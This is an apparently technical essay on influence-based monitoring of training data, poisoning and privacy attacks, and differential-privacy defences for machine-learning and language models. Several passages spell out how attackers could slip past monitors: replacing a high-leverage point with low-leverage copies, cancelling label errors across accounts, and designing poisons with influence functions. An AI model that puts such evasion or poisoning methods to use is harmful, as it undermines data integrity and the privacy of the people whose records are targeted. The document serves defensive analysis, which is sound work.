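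Panda and colleagues' alternative measures how easily one could tell, from the model's behaviour, whether an example was in the training data. They express this as μ, the distance between two bell curves in standard deviations. If μ is 1, a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time will detect a real one only 26% of the time. Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without the example, so they instead compare gradients at many points in one run and use an auxiliary model to cancel out common trends.

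They tested the method on Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter language model that they had fine-tuned on data with 50 planted instructions per topic, written to create negative opinions. For one topic, over 60% of the planted instructions were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. The scores also varied 64% less across three runs, relative to their size. This is a clear improvement, but the attack changed the model's opinions, not necessarily what it relied on, and the ranking still left more than a third of the planted instructions outside the top fifth.

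The estimator's settings also affect its accuracy. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of several methods and compared their predictions with 50 retrained models in each experiment. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the agreement with retraining. The best settings differed between models and data sets, so an operator cannot simply copy them from a published experiment.

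Damping is a particular problem for this monitor because it acts like extra curvature. In the three-point example, a damping of 9 reduces every influence value by a factor of 2.5, just as adding (3,6) does. Changing the damping between two versions of the data could therefore produce a shift that looks just like the attack. Heavy damping can also hide a real shift. With a damping of 100, adding (3,6) lowers the influence values by only 8%. The damping that gives the best predictions of retraining effects may therefore be a poor choice for detecting changes in curvature.

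The choice of queries can also change the result. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the difference in influence between labelled groups ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations depending on which 2,000 prompts the researchers sampled, so even the direction of the difference was not stable. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. An operator who might have to justify an accusation should choose the method, settings and queries before seeing the new data.

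### Checking and paying for influence values at scale

Researchers can compute influence values for large language models at scales where checking those values by retraining is impractical. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured the computing resources needed to trace selected parts of a network on models with up to seven billion parameters, and found that they grew roughly in proportion to model size. Its main retraining experiments used models with at most 160 million parameters.

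*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) needed 270 training runs to check influence scores for a language model with only 67 million parameters. The experiment still did not establish that the scores predict how large an effect retraining would have. The paper also notes that influence functions may miss redundant groups of sentences.

*STRIDE* (2026) compared attribution methods on language models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets of the pre-training data at each size. Its own method took 9.9 hours on the largest model, while two other methods were too slow to finish. But speed matters little if the estimates are inaccurate, and predictions from RDS, an existing method, had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the results of retraining.

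It can also be hard to tell which property of a text caused its influence. Texts about one subject may share a style, and a method may respond to the style rather than the subject. To address this, *Under the Influence* (2026) divides a training corpus into texts with and without a chosen property, then tests whether influence functions find the texts that have it. A similar test of a reliance monitor could use pairs of batches that differ only in whether they contain the attack.

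The compute required depends mostly on how many examples the operator scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the compute for every gradient-based method grew roughly linearly with the number of candidate documents. Its experiments took 2,426 GPU-hours, including 820 for the EK-FAC job. Extra queries can take little compute in comparison. In a data-selection experiment by Heo and colleagues with about 270,000 instruction examples, each additional target took 0.07 GPU-hours once the training gradients were ready.

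A monitor can't keep reusing old gradients, because it has to compare different trained models. It needs a new set of gradients for every version of the data, and repeated runs multiply the computation. A realistic system might use statistics that are quick to compute to screen every supplier's data, and retrain only for the few batches that look suspicious. It would then miss any attack that those statistics didn't flag.

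### Attackers can use influence values too

Rosser and colleagues use the influence function to design poisoned training data. Their attacker first finds the training examples whose influence on a chosen prediction is most negative. The attacker then calculates how small changes to those examples would shift the trained parameters, and edits the examples to push the prediction in the desired direction. No edited example has to show the behaviour the attacker wants.

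Each experiment on CIFAR-10 altered 100 of 45,000 training images and retrained a small network for the last of its ten epochs (passes through the data). The probability of the chosen class rose in all 2,000 experiments, by 23 percentage points on average. The network predicted that class in 10% of experiments before the attack and 37% after. The starting share was 10% because each test image was paired with all ten classes, one of which was the network's original prediction. In the other 1,800 experiments, the attack changed the prediction to the chosen class 547 times, or 30%.

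The attack weakened when the network trained for longer on the altered data, and transferred only weakly between two network designs. It was weaker still on language. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 stories in the training data of an eight-million-parameter model to make it predict one animal's name in place of another. The chosen name usually became more likely, but it overtook the original at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions. The edits changed about a tenth of each story and left obvious nonsense, such as the opening "Once upon a stern", so an ordinary text filter could probably find them.

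*Infusion* changes predictions, so it is not a sensitivity attack. But Rosser and colleagues note that the same method can target any differentiable quantity computed from the model. An attacker could in principle target one of the monitor's statistics instead of a prediction. If that statistic contained the inverse Hessian, the attacker would have to calculate how the curvature changes, which is harder than the calculation for a prediction. The weak language results suggest that current approximations would work poorly for this on text.

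### What would it cost to keep every statistic normal?

An attacker who knows the monitor has to achieve the original aim while keeping the monitored statistics within their usual range. Experiments with other kinds of poisoning suggest a trade-off between these goals. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) combines damage and the risk of detection in one objective, and notes that stealthy attacks can require more resources and achieve less than unrestricted ones. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), giving more weight to stealth made the poisoned data look more like clean data to a filter that measures deviations.

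*TraceGuard* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a trade-off. Poisons that change a model's behaviour need a strong combined push, so a defence that suppresses the push weakens the attack. This reasoning does not apply to (3,6), which changes reliance without pushing the slope in any direction.

A check on leverage would find (3,6), which has a leverage of 0.6, compared with 0.27 for (2,3). The attacker can avoid this check by replacing that one point with nine copies of (1,2). Together, the copies add the same curvature and reduce reliance on (2,3) by the same amount, but each has a leverage of only 0.07, the same as the honest points at x = 1.

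The nine copies still fit the line suspiciously well. The attacker can fix this by varying their labels above and below the line so that the errors cancel, and submitting them from several accounts. The batch then looks like a lot of ordinary, accurate data. It still reduces the payment to whoever supplied (2,3), but no statistic computed from the data would distinguish it from honest competition. To tell the difference, the operator would have to find out where the points came from.

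Monitoring more statistics does not necessarily make the attack much harder. A hundred CIFAR-10 images contain 307,200 adjustable pixel values, and for small changes, holding twenty smooth statistics constant removes at most twenty of those 307,200 dimensions. It matters more whether any of the statistics measures the harm itself. An attacker who wants a model to memorise a record cannot also keep that record's true self-influence low, however many pixels are available. To avoid detection, the attacker has to exploit errors in the self-influence estimate, attack a record that the operator does not check, or stay within the normal variation between runs.

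Standard leakage tests have already missed manipulated models. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes manipulated models that looked normal in accuracy and common membership tests, with average differences below 1%, although the attacker could still identify members of the training set.

### Removing flagged data can leak information

The operator's response to an alarm can create a new dependence on private data. Suppose a filter discards any point whose removal would move the slope of the least-squares line by more than 0.5. In the original three-point data, removing (2,3) moves the slope by 1, so the filter discards that point and the final slope is 3. If someone else's record, (3,6), is also in the data, removing (2,3) moves the slope by only 0.18, so the filter keeps every point and the final slope is 2.

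Before the operator added the filter, including (3,6) changed no prediction. With the filter, it changes the prediction at every input except zero, so anyone who knows the other points can query the model and learn whether (3,6) was in the training data. An attacker could set this up deliberately by submitting a record that stays just below the threshold only when the target is present.

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this kind of leak with filters that remove duplicates. One person's record can determine whether such a filter keeps or removes many other records, and an attacker can then look for the effects of those records on the model. They show that removing duplicates before differentially private training can invalidate the privacy guarantee. The guarantee limits the effect of changing one record in the training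 data, but the filter can turn a change in one original record into changes in many training records.

An influence filter could also leak information about other people's records, because each example's influence depends on the rest of the data. If the operator told contributors which of their records the filter rejected, an attacker could exploit the leak without querying the model. Keeping those decisions private would prevent this, but the trained model would still reflect them. Even if the operator used the monitor only to prompt a manual investigation, any later decision to remove data would still depend on other people's records.

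## Can training limit reliance instead of monitoring it?

A monitor has to notice an attack, and whatever data the operator then removes can leak information about other records. The alternative is to train the model so that no single record can affect it much, whatever else is in the data. Differential privacy is the standard way to do this. It is a property of the training procedure rather than of one trained model. Take any two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives the usual definition: training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

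P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness of training. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, about 2.72. If ε is 8, the limit is about 2,981. The allowance δ is usually tiny, such as 0.00001.

Differential privacy's bound applies to anything computed from the model, so it limits reliance on a record. Suppose 30% of models label a photograph correctly without training on it. At ε = 1, training on the photograph can reduce the 70% failure rate by a factor of at most 2.72, to 26%, so at most 74% of models trained on it can label it correctly. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that when δ is 0, the memorisation score (the probability with the record minus the probability without it) cannot exceed tanh(ε/2). This cap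 is 0.46 at ε = 1 but more than 0.999 at ε = 8, which allows almost any score. The cap applies only to measures with a fixed range, such as probabilities. A loss has no upper limit, so a record can still have a large effect on an average loss.

The definition covers every pair of data sets, including pairs full of an attacker's records. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it therefore protects a user's data even in a poisoned data set. An attacker can raise the model's reliance on a record to the limit but not beyond it.

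### Clip, add noise, keep count

Developers usually train neural networks with differential privacy by using DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step it draws a random batch and computes every example's gradient separately. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, averages the results and adds random Gaussian noise:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (average clipped gradient + noise)

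where η is the step size. If C is 1, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. In a batch of 64, one example can then contribute at most 1/64 to the length of the average, and the noise helps to hide whether it was there at all. Clipping also limits the large gradients that attacks with mislabelled copies depend on.

Each training step reveals a little about the examples in its batch, so the operator must add up the privacy loss over the whole run. The total depends on the clipping limit, the noise, the batch size and the number of steps. Simple addition gives a total ε of at most 10 for 1,000 steps with an ε of 0.01 each. The accounting methods used in practice give a lower total for the same noise.

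Clipping gives no guarantee without the noise. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of one or two billion parameters on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text before a secret and checked whether the model completed the secret. For Llama 3.2, clipping alone cut the share of secrets recovered at 20 repetitions from 95% to 39%, but at 50 repetitions the model completed all of them. For Gemma 3, clipping raised the share recovered at 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%. With noise added, at ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, none of the 9,600 tests recovered a secret.

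Nobody had poisoned those data. *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires* (2026) comes closer to a sensitivity attack, because generated images in the training set made a classifier leak more about the real images. The paper attributes this to larger gradients on unusual real images. Under DP-SGD, a member of the training set scored above a non-member 50.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

### Whose records count as a group?

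The bound is weaker for a group of records than for one. For k records, the factor becomes e^(kε), so eight records at ε = 1 have the same factor, 2,981, as one record at ε = 8. The allowance δ also grows. For exact copies with δ = 0, Che and colleagues derive a slightly tighter limit. At ε = 1, it caps the memorisation score at 0.46 for one copy, 0.63 for two and 0.98 for eight.

The operator chooses what counts as one record, known as the unit of privacy. It may be a photograph, a passage of 512 tokens or everything one person supplied. *DIME* (2026) found that membership inference on image generators fell to near chance at ε = 1, 4 and 10, but notes that a guarantee for each example doesn't account for several photographs of the same person. The guarantee may also cover only part of the training. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that using differential privacy only for fine-tuning leaves the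 pre-training data at risk.

The attacker's own records don't weaken the victim's guarantee. If an attacker adds eight mislabelled copies of a photograph, all eight are in both D and D′, which still differ only in the victim's original. The eight count as a group only in the bound on how much the attacker's batch can change the model. That is why *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) finds that such training resists a small number of poisons and that the protection fades as the number grows. For the roughly 300 camouflage images in *Hidden Poison*, the factor at ε = 1 would be e^300, which is too large to rule out any change in the model's behaviour.

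DP-SGD can limit poisoning more in practice than the group bound guarantees. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that gradients from poisoned examples tend to be larger than clean ones and to point in different directions, so clipping and noise both reduce their influence. *Amulet* (2025) reports that DP-SGD at ε = 1 suppressed a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model when there were few poisoned examples. It also cites earlier studies with conflicting results, including one in which private models were more susceptible than ordinary ones.

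The secrets that Noor and colleagues repeated 50 times are another example. The formal bound for these secrets at ε = 5 is e^250, which is so large that the guarantee did not rule out recovering them. The attacks failed, but a better attack might succeed.

### Did Loss Landscape Poisoning get past the guarantee?

Al Mamun and colleagues claim that their attack, which uses decoys to make a secret number stand out as a point of low loss, survives differential privacy. In their test, DP-SGD did stop the model from writing out the secret. They then searched for it by comparing losses. For each candidate number, the attacker obtains the model's loss on it and the average loss on versions with altered digits, and computes

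score = (average loss on altered versions − loss on candidate) / loss on candidate

If the candidate's loss is 2 and the average loss for its altered versions is 3, the score is 0.5. The attacker ranks the candidates by score because the secret should have a lower loss than its altered versions.

The test used GPT-2 Small, with one nine-digit social security number as the secret, and the attacker controlled the loss function. The table shows results for the poisoned models. In unpoisoned models trained with the same noise, the secret never reached the top 100.

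| Noise | ε | Validation loss | Secret's score, in standard deviations from the mean of the other candidates | Secret's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | top 50 |
| 0.01 | infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | top 5 |
| 0.001 | infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | first |
| 0.0001 | infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | first |

The secret ranked first only where ε was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to break. Those rows also include the only model that was about as good as an unprotected one, with a validation loss of 0.71 against 0.68. At ε = 10, the loss was 4.81, which is equivalent to choosing among about 120 equally likely tokens, compared with about two for the useful model. The experiment therefore does not show an attack succeeding under a finite privacy budget that keeps the model useful, because no setting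 with a finite budget did so.

The rows with a finite ε need a different check. Che and colleagues prove that an attacker's chance of having the secret in a list of guesses is at most

δ + e^ε × (chance of having it there without the record's help)

A random nine-digit number has a one in ten million chance of being among 100 guesses. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows that chance to rise by a factor of at most about 22,000, to 0.2%, plus δ. If the attacker had ranked all billion numbers and the secret had appeared once in training, finding the secret in the top 100 would therefore be strong evidence against the claimed guarantee. At ε = 100 or 500 it would be no evidence, because the bound is above 100% once ε exceeds about 16.

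The scores suggest a far shorter list of candidates. At ε = 10, the secret scored below the average candidate. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the candidates scored higher, so the secret could be in the top 100 only if there were no more than about 130 candidates. Most candidates on a list that short would make the top 100. Such a short list is hard to reconcile with the results for the unpoisoned models, where the secret missed the top 100 every time, but the paper gives no scores for those models.

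The paper doesn't state the size of the candidate set, δ, the unit of privacy or how often the secret appeared in the training data. The number of appearances matters a great deal because two separate records containing the secret would double ε from 10 to 20 and raise the bound on the chance of guessing it correctly in one try from 0.002% to about 49%. A third record would remove the bound. Because the paper tests only one secret, it can report the secret's rank at each noise level but not a recovery rate.

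Differential privacy bounds a record's influence on the loss surface as well as on the parameters, because every loss that an attacker can query is computed from the parameters, and the guarantee covers anything computed from them. Al Mamun and colleagues mistakenly argue that it doesn't bound the influence on the shape of the loss surface. The guarantee holds even if an attacker alters the loss function, as long as training still clips every gradient and adds the noise. It would not cover decoys that gave away the secret's digits, because the decoys would be in both the data set with the secret and the one without it.

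So the guarantee did not fail. It was absent where the attack clearly worked, too loose to exclude anything at ε = 100 and 500, and not seriously tested at ε = 10. The result is still a useful warning to developers who test privacy by prompting a model, because with the lowest noise the model never wrote out the secret, yet its losses identified the secret immediately. A proper test would use many secrets that each appear once, a stated list of candidates, an ε of 10 or less, and comparison models trained on the decoys without the secrets.

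### Accuracy and rare cases

Noor and colleagues measured accuracy on two ordinary tasks: sorting news stories into four topics and deciding which of three logical relationships holds between two sentences.

| Model | News topics, no protection | News topics, ε = 5 | Sentence relations, no protection | Sentence relations, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
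| Gemma 2 (2B) | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma (1B) | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

These losses are heavy, and the last figure is no better than guessing. The losses may be larger than necessary, because every model had the same short training schedule and batches of only 64, and private training usually works better with large batches. In *Amulet*'s backdoor experiment, the loss was at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1, from a baseline of 95.8%.

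Differentially private training also reduces factual knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check the claims. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, which its developers pre-trained at ε = 2. The figure was 50.4% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and 39.1% for GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and was probably never trained on the articles.

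Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to find out how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them even at that rate. Differential privacy should in principle allow a model to learn what many records have in common, but here the noise prevented much of that learning too.

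Some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose only one patient in the training data has a certain disease, and a model trained without that patient's record would recognise the disease 5% of the time. At ε = 1, including the record can raise this to at most 14%. Better engineering can't remove that limit, since learning the disease from one record means relying on that record. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses DP-SGD in a two-layer image network and finds that its error on rare, atypical examples is significantly larger than its overall error. Clipping shrinks the updates that would let the network memorise these examples' unusual features, and the noise disrupts what remains. The paper's experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 support the analysis.

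### Duplicates, caps and partitions

Removing duplicates takes much less compute and deals with a common cause of accidental leakage. When Noor and colleagues repeated the same 50 secrets at different rates in Gemma 2, the share they recovered rose from 0% at one occurrence to 36% at five and 90% at ten. But sensitivity attacks can expose a record that appears only once. The decoys in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* contain different numbers, so a filter for exact duplicates would keep them. It would find the identical images in *Truth Serum*, but an attacker can use similar pictures instead. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that filtering duplicates can also create a new leak.

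A cap on each supplier's share of the training data would have to be very low. Tramèr and colleagues needed eight images per target, or 0.02% of the training set. With 50,000 images, a 1% cap would let one supplier add 500, enough to attack 62 people. The federated experiment by Al Mamun and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of a cap. The malicious participant had 10,000 examples, as many as each of the nine honest ones, so it had one tenth of the weight in the average. The attack still exposed most of the targeted secrets.

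Capping the number of records each supplier may contribute is more useful when combined with differential privacy. With a cap of four records, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each record becomes one of ε = 4 for each supplier. An attacker can get around the cap by opening several accounts.

An operator can also train separate models on separate partitions of the data and combine their predictions by vote. If each supplier's data stay in one partition, poison from one supplier cannot change how a model trained on another partition treats the victim's record. The data have to be partitioned by supplier, however. SISA also trains on separate shards, yet the deletion-activated backdoor of Zhao and colleagues worked against it. Federated learning doesn't provide this separation either, because it merges the models, even though it keeps the data apart.

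Each partition gets only one vote, but that vote can decide the answer. If ten models split five to five, the eleventh breaks the tie, and one record in its partition might determine how it votes. An attacker could try to create such a tie. Adding noise to the vote counts protects against this and can provide a differential privacy guarantee. Partitioning also leaves each model with less data, which lowers its accuracy and makes it rely more on each example.

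### What a bound leaves to the monitor

A bound on reliance works without an alarm, a wrong output or a list of likely targets. It also covers leaks that a monitor might not measure. Che and colleagues construct a model that reveals a secret after a special trigger but, on the text of a training record, behaves exactly like a model that never trained on that record, so any score based on the loss on that text would be zero. Differential privacy limits this kind of leak as long as whoever trains the model follows the procedure.

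Differentially private training could also weaken the attack in *Hard to Forget*, which makes deletion slow. For any one record, a differentially private model already resembles a model trained without it, so it meets the condition for certified removal of that record, at the same ε and δ, without any change to the model. The operator would have to retrain only after so many deletions that the group privacy bound became too loose.

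But the bound doesn't identify an attacker, and it limits only how high reliance can go. Adding the point (3,6) to the least-squares fit reduced the model's reliance on (2,3), and an upper limit doesn't prevent that. Payments are even harder to protect because they usually depend on a supplier's rank or share. If private training halves every supplier's influence, the shares stay the same, and a supplier who inflated a score keeps the extra money. The noise also makes scores vary more between training runs, so an honest supplier would find it harder to show that a payment was wrong.
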